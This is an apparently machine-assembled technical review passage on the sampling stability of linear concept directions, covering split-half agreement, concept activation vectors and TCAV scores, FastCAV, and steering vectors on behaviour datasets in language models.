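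Kahveci and colleagues recommend splitting the trials for each stimulus equally between the two halves, because a repeat of the experiment would use the same stimuli. Said and colleagues instead keep each topic within one half to test for agreement across topics.

The correction also helps in comparing directions from different kinds of text. Even if native and translated sentences had the same true direction, sampling error would keep the cosine between the fitted directions below 1. Its expected value is the geometric mean of the two corrected agreements, r₁′ and r₂′:

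h = √(r₁′ · r₂′)

For E4B on Hausa, agreement is 0.762 with native text and 0.633 with machine translations from English, so h is 0.82. The observed cosine is 0.58, which suggests that the two kinds of text have different true directions. The gap between h and the cosine was distinguishable from zero in seven of fifteen comparisons with machine translations, and in none with human translations. When Said and colleagues translated native sentences into English and back, the cosine exceeded h in all fifteen comparisons. Both directions come from the same original sentences and share much of their sampling error, but h is calculated as if their errors were independent.

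*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to patient data. It compares the cosine between two mean-difference directions with the split-half agreement of each, because even two estimates of the same direction would have a cosine below 1.

### Tokenizers, writers and topics

A tokenizer splits text into the tokens a model processes. The average number of tokens per word, known as fertility, is about 1.14 in English, 1.78 to 2.03 in Hausa and 2.57 to 2.95 in Yoruba. Agreement is highest in English and lowest in Yoruba, but three languages are too few to show that tokenization is the cause, even with four models tested on each. The languages also differ in grammar and in how much training data the models had for each.

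The translated texts are a further reason for doubt, because the choice of sentences had a large effect on agreement even with the same language, tokenizer and layer. When Said and colleagues used the final token, machine-translated Yoruba produced higher agreement than native Yoruba in all four models, with 0.453 against 0.185 in the 12B model. Human translations produced lower agreement than native text in all four.

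Three native authors per language each wrote a separate block of topics, so splitting the data by topic also partly splits it by author. Incomplete records of who wrote what prevented a test on new authors.

To test how much the choice of topics matters, Said and colleagues split the 25 topics into selection and evaluation sets in twenty different ways. With the final token, English ranked first, Hausa second and Yoruba third in all 77 comparisons where every language had an eligible layer. With averaged tokens, this order held in 56 of 65 comparisons. The agreement values varied widely. For E2B on Yoruba, they ranged from −0.117 to 0.275, and the procedure chose 12 different layers in 18 splits. All the splits reuse the same 100 pairs, all about pleasure and annoyance, so they provide little evidence of whether the ranking would hold for new topics or another concept.

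### Moral concepts and the 0.8 threshold

Small samples are a problem for other concepts too. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained six linear probes on OLMo-2 1B, a language model with 16 layers and 2,048 dimensions. Each probe separates sentences about one moral concern, such as harm, fairness or loyalty, from matched neutral sentences. Each concept had only 32 training pairs, so Reblitz-Richardson redrew the pairs with replacement 200 times, refitted the probe each time and computed the cosine between the new direction and the one fitted to the original pairs. A direction counted as stable if its mean cosine was above 0.8.

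In the first three layers, all six concepts fell below the threshold, with values from 0.740 to 0.796, although the probes were 87.5% to 100% accurate. Each test set had only 16 sentences, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%. From the seventh layer on, all values but one were between 0.80 and 0.85, and Reblitz-Richardson based the main conclusions on those layers.

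A threshold of 0.8 is less demanding than it sounds, because each redraw comes from the same data as the direction it is compared with. Kahveci and colleagues found that a related method, which correlates two samples drawn with replacement from the same trials, strongly overestimates reliability. For a mean difference, a redraw keeps the full sample's error and adds a new error of about the same size, so the expected cosine is about 1/√2, or 0.71, even with random labels. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to only about 0.44 between directions from two separate full-size samples. Trained probes may behave differently, but by this calculation the 0.74 in the early layers is close to the value for random labels, while the 0.85 in the late layers indicates moderate agreement.

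This matters for the study's main result, the angles between the six directions. Their average cosine is 0.23 to 0.27 in the later layers, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts at one of those layers. Independent errors move such cosines towards zero, so instability is unlikely to have produced the similarity between the moral directions, but it does make the true size of that similarity uncertain.

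### Stable directions for length

High agreement can also mislead, because the direction may consistently capture something other than the intended concept. Said and colleagues checked whether sentence length was such a confound. To estimate a length direction, they averaged the two representations in each pair, then took the difference between the means for pairs above and below the median word count. They considered a layer eligible only if the absolute cosine between the length and sentiment directions was below 0.15.

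Without that rule, the procedure would have chosen layer 2 for AfroLlama on Yoruba with averaged tokens. Agreement there was 0.943 on the selection topics, higher than any value in the table above, but the supposed sentiment direction was almost identical to the length direction, with a cosine of 0.997.

The averaging may be responsible. The average includes a special token at the start of each text, and in many language models that token's vector is far larger than the others. Its share of the average shrinks as the text gets longer, which would move all the averaged vectors along one line. If pleased and annoyed messages differed even slightly in length, the difference between their means could fall along the same line.

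No layer met the 0.15 limit in this case, so Said and colleagues report no result for it. At a limit of 0.20, layer 32 would have qualified, with an agreement of 0.385. Across limits from 0.10 to 0.25, the chosen layer or its eligibility changed in eight of 24 combinations. The rule covers only length, so a direction that passes it may still reflect another surface feature of the sentences.

More data does not remove this kind of confound. In *Molecules Meet Language*, Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026) studied a network that compresses a molecule's text notation into 256 numbers and reconstructs the molecule from them. They fitted linear regressions to predict chemical properties from those numbers and used the weights as directions. With about 635,000 training molecules, they had about 2,500 examples per dimension, whereas the moral probes had one example for every 32 dimensions. Over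 100 bootstrap refits, the median cosine between the refitted and full-data directions was close to 1 for nearly every property.

Elabid and colleagues caution that this stability does not rule out confounding. The number of heavy atoms (those other than hydrogen) has a rank correlation of 0.976 with the length of the molecule's notation, and its direction lies close to the direction for length. Moving along the heavy-atom direction produced molecules with more heavy atoms, which Elabid and colleagues take as a sign that the network represents more than notation length. But moving along a direction for length might do the same, because larger molecules have longer notations.

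To remove the confound, they subtracted the part of each property they could predict from four features of the notation, including its length, and refitted the directions. The share of variance the regression explained for heavy atoms fell from 0.975 to 0.655. The new directions were still highly stable and still overlapped with the directions for those four features more than random directions did.

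## Concept directions in image classifiers: random reference images and fitting time

The sentiment and moral directions each came from two matched sets of sentences. For image classifiers, researchers often collect only one set, such as photographs of striped things, and fit a direction that separates it from random images. Because random images are plentiful, researchers can easily draw a new set, refit the direction and see how far it moves. Wenkmann and Garreau did this to find out how many random images a stable direction needs. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) used the same procedure in *FastCAV* to test whether a simple mean can replace a trained classifier.

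### Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced concept activation vectors in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* to describe what a classifier responds to in terms such as "striped" or "red" instead of single pixels. An analyst collects images that show the concept (30 were enough for some of their experiments) and a set of random images, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations at one layer. In a convolutional layer, these form a grid of width, height and channels, which the analyst flattens into one vector. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector v is the direction of this linear probe, whose negative class is the random images, which can show anything.

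An accurate vector shows that the layer carries the concept, but not that the network uses it. To test for use, Kim and colleagues measure whether a class's output rises when the activations move along v. For an input x, the sensitivity of class k to the concept is

S(x) = ∇gₖ(h(x)) · v

where h(x) is the activation vector at the chosen layer and gₖ is the function that the remaining layers compute from it, ending in the score for class k. The TCAV score (TCAV stands for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of the class's inputs with positive sensitivity:

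TCAV = (inputs of class k with S(x) > 0) / (all inputs of class k)

If the "zebra" output rises along the "striped" vector for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.9. A score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect. The score depends only on the sign of S(x), so a tiny positive sensitivity counts as much as a large one.

Any two sets of images yield a vector, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the vector many times, typically 500, with a different random set each time, and use a t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5. This rejects vectors whose scores scatter around 0.5. But it is a weak test of importance, because the standard error shrinks as the number of runs grows. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, a mean of 0.52 over 500 runs is highly significant. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, since testing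 one concept at one layer requires fitting 500 classifiers.

### The 1/N theorem

Wenkmann and Garreau analyse the vector that ridge-penalised logistic regression produces from n concept examples and N random ones. They hold the concept examples fixed and let N grow without limit. This matches common practice, because someone has to label concept images by hand, while random images are very easy to obtain. They count about 50 images per concept on average in Broden, the usual source of concept images.

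Their theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The random examples surround the mean of the concept examples. In every direction from that mean, at least some fixed share of them lies beyond some fixed distance.
- The classifier's intercept α falls at the right rate as the classes become more unequal, so that N·exp(α) settles at a finite constant.
- The fitted vector β_N converges to a fixed vector β_∞.
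- The activations have light tails, meaning that extreme values are very rare. Any layer with bounded activations meets this condition.

It then follows that

√N (β_N − β_∞) → Normal(0, Σ)

For large N, the fitted vectors scatter around their limit with a covariance of about Σ/N. Under one more technical condition, which stops rare extreme fits from dominating the average, the total variance (the trace of the covariance matrix) also falls as 1/N, so ten times as many random examples give a tenth of the variance. Much of the result depends on the third assumption, which already includes the vector's convergence, and the theorem adds the rate.

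For the mean difference the result takes two lines. The vector is x̄ − z̄, where x̄ is the mean of the concept examples and z̄ the mean of the random ones. Since x̄ is fixed, all the variance comes from z̄, and an average of N independent examples has a total variance of

tr(Σ_z)/N

where Σ_z is the covariance of the random examples. This holds exactly at every N. Wenkmann and Garreau also derive a 1/N rate for support vector machines, which are linear classifiers that look for the widest gap between two classes, and for a nonlinear extension of them.

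Their equations also show where the logistic vector ends up:

β_∞ = (n/λ)(x̄ − z̃)

Here λ is the strength of the penalty and z̃ is a weighted mean of the random examples, with each example z weighted in proportion to exp(β_∞·z), so random images that resemble the concept count most. In the limit, logistic regression therefore also gives a kind of mean difference, and the concept images affect its direction only through their average. Drawing more random images brings the vector closer to the limit for the pool they come from, but a different pool can have a different limit.

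### How well the experiments fit

Wenkmann and Garreau varied N from 10 to 300. At each value they fitted 50 vectors, each with a fresh set of random examples from a pool of between 1,000 (images) and 50,000 (texts), and computed the total variance. They repeated the whole procedure ten times. The experiments covered four kinds of data:

- images, with the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" in ResNet-50 and several other classifiers;
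- census records, with the concepts "male" and "female" in a small network that predicts income;
- film reviews, with sets of positive, negative and neutral adjectives in a BERT classifier and a small language model;
- images paired with text, in the vision-language models CLIP and LLaVA-1.5.

They conclude that the variance falls roughly as 1/N throughout, but the curves they fitted, of the form a/N + b, are less uniform. In a pure 1/N decline, b = 0 and the variance drops 30-fold between N = 10 and N = 300. The table gives the drop implied by the published values of a and b.

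| Estimator | ResNet-50, block 2 | ResNet-50, block 3 | BERT, layer 2 | BERT, layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 21-fold | 30-fold | 30-fold | 30-fold |
| Logistic regression | 6.9-fold | 7.5-fold | 3.9-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Support vector machine | 1.6-fold | 1.4-fold | 2.2-fold | 1.9-fold |

Only the mean difference behaves as the theorem describes. For logistic regression, most of the variance remaining at N = 300 comes from the constant b, which more random images would not remove if the curve continued in the same way. For the support vector machine, using 30 times as many random images did not halve the variance in ResNet-50.

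This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns the limit of very large N. In layers with many thousands of coordinates, 300 images may be too few to get near that limit. The support vector machine probably has another source of noise, because the usual implementation trains by stochastic gradient descent, which visits the examples in random order. Two runs on identical data can therefore end at different vectors. Someone choosing between 50 and 300 random images should not expect a sixfold gain in stability from a trained classifier.

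Wenkmann and Garreau also varied the fitting procedure for the logistic vectors in the income network. A stronger penalty lowered the variance, and changing how the activations were normalised affected it noticeably. The random seed used to initialise the classifier made almost no difference, so the variation in this network came from the choice of random examples.

### Why the score can stay noisy when the vector settles

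The sensitivity S(x) is a linear function of the vector, so its variance also falls as 1/N. The variance of the TCAV score may not fall at that rate, because the score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities. Suppose an input's estimated sensitivity has a standard deviation of 1/√N around its true value.

| True sensitivity | Chance of the wrong sign, N = 10 | Chance of the wrong sign, N = 300 |
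|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | practically 0 |
| 0.05 | 44% | 19% |
| 0 (either sign equally likely) | 50% | 50% |

An input whose sensitivity is exactly zero never settles, however precisely one estimates the vector, and one whose sensitivity is close to zero settles only at a very large N. Wenkmann and Garreau call these inputs borderline points.

Borderline inputs add the most variance to the score when they flip together. This is likely, because every input in a run uses the same vector. Suppose a class has 100 images, of which 80 are clearly positive and 20 have a true sensitivity of zero. Whatever the value of N, the variance of the score is 0.0005 if the 20 flip independently and 0.01 if they always flip together, since the score then jumps between 0.8 and 1.0.

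In the experiments, the variance of the score usually fell at first and then levelled off. With logistic regression, the fitted curves imply a 3.6-fold drop between N = 10 and N = 300 at block 2 of ResNet-50 and a 2.3-fold drop at layer 4 of BERT. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute the plateau largely to borderline points. That can't be the whole explanation, because the logistic vectors themselves stopped improving at much the same rate. With mean-difference vectors, the variance of the score at the same BERT layer fell 30-fold without levelling off.

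Averaging several scores avoids this problem. Kim and colleagues' software divides R random images into s separate sets of N = R/s, computes a score from each and reports the mean. Because the sets do not overlap, the scores are independent for a given set of concept images, so the variance of their mean is the variance of a single score divided by s. Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed this decline in variance by dividing 2,000 random images into varying numbers of sets.

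Whether splitting a fixed supply of images helps depends on the plateau. If a single score has variance a/N + b, the mean of s scores has variance

a/R + b/s

Splitting lowers only the second term. At block 2 of ResNet-50, where a is 0.0396 and b is 0.00134, the variance is 0.0015 for one run with 300 images and 0.0003 for ten runs with 30 images each. For the mean-difference scores at layer 4 of BERT, b is practically zero, so splitting would not help.

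Very small sets also bias the score toward 0.5. Averaging over many runs makes the score steadier but does not remove this bias. In the example above, an input with a true sensitivity of 0.05 should always count as positive, but at N = 10 it does so in only 56% of runs.

### Spending a fixed computing budget

Fitting time grew in proportion to N for the mean difference, logistic regression and the support vector machine alike. On the census data, the mean difference had the lowest variance for any given amount of time. Wenkmann and Garreau make two recommendations, depending on what the analyst needs:

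1. For a stable vector, for instance to steer a model or remove a bias from it, use the mean difference and put the whole budget into one large N.
2. For a stable TCAV score, use several runs with a moderate N and average the scores. Doubling the number of runs doubles the number of fits, although in their experiments it raised the total time only about 1.5-fold.

They add that the right numbers have to be worked out afresh for each network, layer and implementation.

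Both recommendations concern variation from the random images only, because the concept images stay the same in every fit. If these were a fresh sample as well, the variance of the mean difference would be

tr(Σ_x)/n + tr(Σ_z)/N

where Σ_x is the covariance of the concept images. With 50 concept images, 300 random ones and the same spread in both sets, the first term makes up 86% of the total. A vector could then look very stable in these experiments and still change a good deal if someone else collected the photographs of stripes. A supplementary experiment does vary the concept set, by drawing subsets of different sizes from a single collection. Larger subsets gave more stable vectors on all four kinds of data. But subsets of one collection share its source and its way of defining the concept, so they can't show what a new collection would do.

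### Replacing the classifier with a mean

Schmalwasser and colleagues were mainly concerned with time. Their method, FastCAV, computes the mean μ of all the images, concept and random together, and then averages the concept images' deviations from it:

v ∝ (1/n_c) ∑ (h(x) − μ), summed over the n_c concept images

The result, scaled to length 1, equals the mean-difference direction, because μ lies on the line between the two class means. The classification threshold is at μ. *ConEx* (2026), a method that explains image classifiers with heat maps, also uses mean differences as its concept vectors, on the grounds that they are less sensitive to perturbations than vectors from trained classifiers.

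For n images with d coordinates each, FastCAV makes one pass over the data, taking O(nd) operations. Solving a support vector machine exactly takes O(dn²) when d is larger than n. Stochastic gradient descent takes O(Tnd), where T is the number of passes. Schmalwasser and colleagues used it as the baseline because it was the fastest of the three implementations they tried. With 120 images and the 341,197 coordinates of an average ResNet50 layer in their study, one pass involves about 41 million numbers. The number of operations grows in proportion to d for both FastCAV and stochastic gradient descent, but FastCAV saves computation by making only one, very simple pass.

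The experiments covered eight image networks and 48 concepts from Broden, mostly textures. Each fit used 60 concept images and 60 random images from ImageNet, and the random set was redrawn 30 times. Accuracy is measured on images not used in the fit, and stability is the mean pairwise cosine between the 30 resulting vectors. The table shows averages over layers for one convolutional network and for ViT-B/16, a transformer.

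| Network | Method | Seconds | Accuracy | Cosine between refits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | FastCAV | 1.1 | 0.89 | 0.816 |
| ResNet50 | Support vector machine | 135.4 | 0.87 | 0.400 |
| ViT-B/16 | FastCAV | 1.1 | 0.82 | 0.787 |
| ViT-B/16 | Support vector machine | 50.5 | 0.81 | 0.408 |

Schmalwasser and colleagues report an average speed-up of 46.4-fold and a maximum of 63.6-fold, which match the timings for the last layer before classification. Averaged over layers, the speed-up for ResNet50 is about 123-fold. For RegNetY, whose layers average 1.9 million coordinates, the support vector machine had not finished after four days.

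The size of the speed-up also depends on the choice of baseline. In a smaller rerun, Schmalwasser and colleagues added other classifiers, among them ridge classification, which fits the labels by penalised least squares. These are the results for ResNet50:

| Method | Seconds | Accuracy | Cosine between refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastCAV | 0.016 | 0.89 | 0.791 |
| Ridge classification | 0.314 | 0.93 | 0.602 |
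| Support vector machine | 2.908 | 0.87 | 0.398 |
| Fisher's discriminant | 7.827 | 0.72 | 0.077 |
| Logistic regression | 8.375 | 0.92 | 0.652 |

Ridge classification took about a ninth of the support vector machine's time and was more accurate than FastCAV. FastCAV was 20 times faster than ridge classification, and its vectors agreed best. An analyst who only wants to know whether a layer carries a concept might reasonably prefer ridge classification here, but FastCAV's mean difference is the better choice if the vector itself must be reproducible. On chest X-rays, the three methods tested had accuracies of 0.71 or 0.72. Agreement between refits was 0.79 for FastCAV, 0.46 for the support vector machine and 0.50 for a sparse form of logistic regression.

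Schmalwasser and colleagues used the time FastCAV saved to track concepts while a ResNet50 trained for 90 epochs. After every epoch they fitted vectors at four layers against 100 random sets, for a total of 36,000 vectors per concept. At the speeds in the rerun, fitting these would take roughly ten minutes with FastCAV and 29 hours with the support vector machine. The vectors' accuracy and the network's own accuracy both rose abruptly whenever the learning rate dropped. Some textures became harder to detect in deeper layers. For example, "wave" ranked first among the concepts in the first block and 32nd in the last. The time needed to probe every layer of a large language model can likewise be estimated by multiplying the number of vectors by the time it takes to fit each one.

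### When the two methods coincide

Schmalwasser and colleagues give conditions under which the mean difference and the support vector machine find the same direction. The concept and random activations must both be Gaussian and equal in number, and the within-class covariance must be isotropic, meaning that the activations in each class vary equally in all directions. Fisher's discriminant then reduces to the mean difference because its matrix S is a multiple of the identity.

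Amnon Shashua showed in 1999 that a support vector machine's boundary equals Fisher's discriminant computed only on the support vectors, the examples at or inside the edge of the gap between the classes. The two classifiers agree if every example is a support vector, and in high dimensions most examples are. At the last layer of ResNet50 before classification, 77% of the concept images and 98% of the random images were support vectors. In ViT-B/16, the shares were 73% and 79%.

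Real activations are far from isotropic, so the argument explains only why the two methods should be similar. The average cosine between their vectors was 0.84 in ResNet50 and 0.82 in ViT-B/16. The approximation occasionally fails. For one concept in a late layer of ViT-B/16, the support vector machine was 95% accurate and FastCAV 55%, little better than guessing. Schmalwasser and colleagues suspect that the class means there were close together compared with the spread of the images, a case in which the within-class covariance matters a great deal. The two methods' accuracies differed by more than 25 percentage points for 2.8% of the vectors, and FastCAV was more accurate for nearly two thirds of these.

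### How much of the stability gain is real

FastCAV's stability of 0.816, about twice the support vector machine's 0.400, comes partly from the protocol. As in Wenkmann and Garreau's main experiments, all 30 fits share the same concept images, and in a mean difference those images contribute the same vector x̄ every time. Even if the 60 "concept" images were random, two refits would have an expected cosine of about 0.5, because they would share half of their noise.

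A cosine of 0.816 means that the random images account for about 18.4% of the vector's squared length. If the 60 concept images contribute the same amount of noise, changing them too would lower the cosine to about 0.63 (0.816 − 0.184). For ViT-B/16, the same calculation lowers the cosine from 0.787 to 0.57. Images of a single texture may vary less than random photographs, in which case the true values would be higher.

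The support vector machine also has the same concept images in every fit, but they do less to stabilise its vectors. It weights examples by where they lie relative to the boundary, so a new random set also changes how much each concept image counts. Its optimiser adds further variation. Schmalwasser and colleagues cite both effects to explain their result, noting that FastCAV's vectors differ only through the estimate of the overall mean, whereas the baseline is refitted from scratch with a non-deterministic algorithm.

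The rerun shows roughly how much the choice of baseline matters. On ResNet50, ridge classification and logistic regression had self-agreement scores of 0.60 and 0.65, between half and two thirds of the way from the support vector machine's score to FastCAV's. On ViT-B/16, they scored 0.51 and 0.59, between a third and just over half of the way. The mean difference is therefore more stable than any trained classifier in the comparison, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures. Ridge classification and logistic regression differ from the support vector machine in more than their optimisers, so isolating the optimiser's effect would require refitting the support vector machine on identical images with different seeds.

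### Changing the images

All these refits draw their random images from one source. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) changed the source of both classes in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They fitted vectors for the same 32 concepts in a scene-recognition ResNet18, once on ADE20k and once on Pascal, two labelled image collections. The vectors separated the concepts well within their own collection, with a mean AUROC of 0.920 on ADE20k and 0.881 on Pascal, but the mean cosine similarity between a concept's two vectors was only 0.087.

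| Concept | AUROC, ADE20k | AUROC, Pascal | Cosine between the two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.966 | 0.930 | 0.267 |
| Person | 0.922 | 0.921 | 0.253 |
| Water | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.078 |
| Sofa | 0.959 | 0.912 | −0.009 |
| Rock | 0.926 | 0.828 | −0.024 |

"Ceiling" had the highest cosine of the 32 concepts. Two vectors for "sofa" were perpendicular, even though each ranked more than 90% of image pairs correctly.

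Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the disagreement comes from differences between the collections. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom images tend to be close-ups of a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. A "bed" vector from Pascal could therefore also represent people and animals. Some of the disagreement must also be sampling error, since a concept that appears in 1% of the images has few positive examples. Only measuring the split-half agreement within each collection could show how much. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing a collection that resembles the network's training data.

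Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, treat the vector as a random quantity and derive its mean and covariance from the distributions of the concept and non-concept images. They find that the vector can depend strongly on the non-concept images, which analysts choose rather arbitrarily, and they demonstrate an attack that exploits this dependence.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, found this problem in a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. Their concepts were features that dermatologists look for, such as regular or irregular blood vessels. With random skin images as negatives, the vectors were only 50 to 65% accurate. Using images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature raised accuracy to 60 to 75%. But the vector for regular vessels now had a positive cosine with only one other concept, its opposite,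 irregular vessels, a pattern that was absent with random negatives. Nicolson and colleagues think this happened because the two concepts shared a negative set, so both vectors pointed away from the same images. They concluded that neither version gave meaningful TCAV scores for the medical concepts.

### Changing the layer

Vectors from different layers have different coordinates, so one cannot simply take the cosine between them. Nicolson and colleagues compare their effects instead. Let f be the function that turns the activations a of an earlier layer into those of a later one. Two vectors v₁ and v₂ are consistent if adding v₁ at the earlier layer always has the same result as adding v₂ at the later one:

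f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂ for every input

They prove that this is possible only if f is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats with period v₁. A network is very unlikely to have that form. In ResNet-50, the vectors for "striped" at neighbouring layers were more consistent than random vectors but clearly not equivalent. Even when Nicolson and colleagues searched directly for the later vector that best matched the earlier one, an error remained.

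The choice of layer can change the conclusion. The "striped" vectors in ResNet-50 were more than 96% accurate at every layer tested. The TCAV scores at the deepest of these layers indicated that stripes make the network more likely to predict "tiger" or "leopard", but the scores at earlier layers indicated no such influence.

Nicolson and colleagues measured how common such conflicts are by counting how many layers put a concept's score on the same side of the value that random vectors give. Their measure is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.868 over 16 concepts and 6 classes in ResNet-50. In 14% of cases it was 0.5 or lower, meaning that at least a quarter of the layers put the score on the opposite side from the majority. On a synthetic dataset of coloured shapes, it was 0.5 or lower in 23% of cases.

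More random images or more runs would not resolve such a conflict, because each layer's score would settle at its own value. Accuracy may not resolve it either. Nicolson and colleagues tested the melanoma network for "ruler", since doctors often photograph a suspicious lesion next to one and a network might learn to use the ruler as a shortcut. One layer's score indicated that a ruler makes a melanoma diagnosis more likely and a deeper layer's score indicated the opposite, but the accuracies of the two vectors differed by less than one percentage point.

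## Steering vectors on 36 behaviour datasets: whether a stable direction works better

Steering tests a direction more directly than a probe score does, because researchers can measure how much steering changes the model's output. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found that a steering vector's effect varies greatly from one input to the next. Braun then used 36 behaviours to look for properties of the training data that predict which vectors work. Braun also measured how quickly each vector stabilises as the sample grows, which makes it possible to check whether stable vectors steer better.

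### Building the vector

Each behaviour has a dataset of 1,000 two-choice questions, on subjects such as seeking wealth, accepting changes to one's goals or holding a particular religious view. One question in the dataset on impatience offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Braun applied a method called contrastive activation addition to Llama 2 7B Chat, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions:

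1. Append the answer that matches the behaviour (here "B", 10 dollars now) to the question and record the layer-13 representation at that answer's token.
2. Append the other answer ("A") and record the representation again.
3. Subtract the representation for "A" from the one for "B".
4. Average these differences over 250 questions.

The result is a mean-difference vector, which Braun leaves at its original length. Braun steers by adding the vector at layer 13 while the model answers 500 other questions from the same dataset.

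Braun measures the effect in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The effect on a question is how much steering changes the matching answer's logit minus the other answer's. An increase of 1 multiplies the odds of the matching answer by about 2.7. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same experiments, reports an average effect of 1.30, which multiplies the odds by 3.7. But steering made the matching answer less likely on 33.2% of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

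### How quickly the vectors settle

For each dataset, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs. He then drew 25 random subsets at each of several sizes, from 15 to 150 pairs, and measured the cosine similarity between each subset's vector and the reference. For most datasets, the average similarity was above 0.9 at 100 pairs and above 0.95 at 150.

The subsets come from the same 500 pairs as the reference, which raises these values. Let q be the squared length of the noise in one pair's difference, divided by the squared length of the true mean difference. By the signal-and-noise formula for mean differences, a subset of m pairs from a pool of N then has an expected cosine with the pool's vector of

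√((1 + q/N) / (1 + q/m))

Even without any true difference, a vector from 100 of the 500 pairs would have a cosine of 0.45 with the vector from all 500, because they share pairs. With 150 pairs, the cosine would be 0.55. A cosine of 0.9 at 100 pairs corresponds to a q (the noise variance of one pair divided by the squared length of the true mean difference) of about 31. At that q, a vector from 100 pairs has a cosine of 0.87 with the true mean difference, so sharing pairs raises the cosine by only about 0.03. Two vectors from separate sets of 100 pairs would have a cosine of only 0.76, since each has its own noise.

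### Agreement between pairs as a predictor

Braun's main predictor is directional agreement, the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector computed from them. It correlated significantly with the average effect, the share of questions that moved the wrong way, and the datasets' ranking by steerability. Steerability here is the slope of the average logit gap as the multiplier on the vector rises from −1.5 to 1.5.

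The table gives the directional agreement that Braun and colleagues report for six groups of datasets. The other columns are estimates from the formula above.

| Steerability rank | Directional agreement | 100 pairs against their pool of 500 | Two separate samples of 100 | Two separate samples of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 (most steerable) | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 7–12 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
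| 13–18 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 19–24 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 25–30 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 31–36 (least steerable) | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.89 |

Vectors from the more steerable datasets stabilise with fewer pairs, because directional agreement and stability both depend on the same quantity, q. But with 250 pairs, even in the least steerable group, vectors from separate samples should have an agreement of about 0.89. Steering still moved about half the questions in that group the wrong way. Sampling error is too small to explain this, and collecting more pairs would hardly change the vectors. Braun concludes that no single direction represents these behaviours well.

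The vectors' lengths may explain some of the variation in average effect between datasets. A steering vector is an average of individual differences, and when these point in different directions, they partly cancel and make the vector shorter. In the most steerable datasets, a typical individual difference is about twice as long as the steering vector, and in the least steerable ones it is more than four times as long. Since Braun used the same multiplier for all the vectors, the steering was also weaker on the least steerable datasets. Length doesn't explain well why some questions moved the wrong way, because a longer vector would normally enlarge an effect without reversing it.

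### Correlations in newer models

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested such predictors on six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and 38 datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety. They built the vectors in the same way and also measured steerability as a slope. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋)

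Here μ is the mean difference, and the two traces are the total variances of the positive and negative activations. The table shows Pearson correlations with steerability over all combinations of dataset and layer.

| Measure | Range over the six models | Controlling for dataset | Controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69–0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63–0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
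| Manifold capacity | 0.47–0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16–0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Manifold capacity is higher when a linear boundary can separate the two classes in fewer random dimensions. Of the four measures, it is the most similar to a probe's accuracy, and it predicted steering less well than the signal-to-noise ratio in every model. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the individual differences spread over.

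By the same formula, this ratio also determines stability. If the two activations in a pair vary independently, the agreement between vectors from separate samples of n pairs is about

n·SNR / (1 + n·SNR)

If two datasets have ratios of 0.5 and 0.05, their agreements with 20 pairs each are 0.91 and 0.50, and the difference would correctly suggest which one is easier to steer. With 500 pairs each, the agreements are 0.996 and 0.96, so both vectors look stable, even though the ratios and whatever they imply for steering have not changed. Agreement is therefore a useful predictor only when every vector comes from the same small number of pairs.

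Bhattarai and Alhanai also simulated activations with a known true direction. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the mean difference matched that direction. They suggest that steering works better when the vector has recovered the behaviour's true direction. In Braun's least steerable datasets, however, a vector computed from 250 pairs should have a cosine of about 0.94 with the true mean difference. If those vectors miss the direction the model uses, the true mean difference must also differ from that direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai caution that their results are correlational and don't establish a cause.

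### Stable vectors that steer badly

Braun also lists a convergence value for each dataset, which is the average cosine similarity between vectors computed from small subsets and the vector computed from the full dataset. Braun does not give the subset size for these values, but they are close to what the formula predicts for about ten pairs. Across the 36 datasets, convergence has a rank correlation of about 0.74 with steerability.

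The datasets ranked 29th and 32nd for steerability are clear exceptions to the pattern. Their convergence values are 0.87 and 0.90, about the same as the most steerable dataset's 0.90, so stability would suggest that their vectors are among the best.

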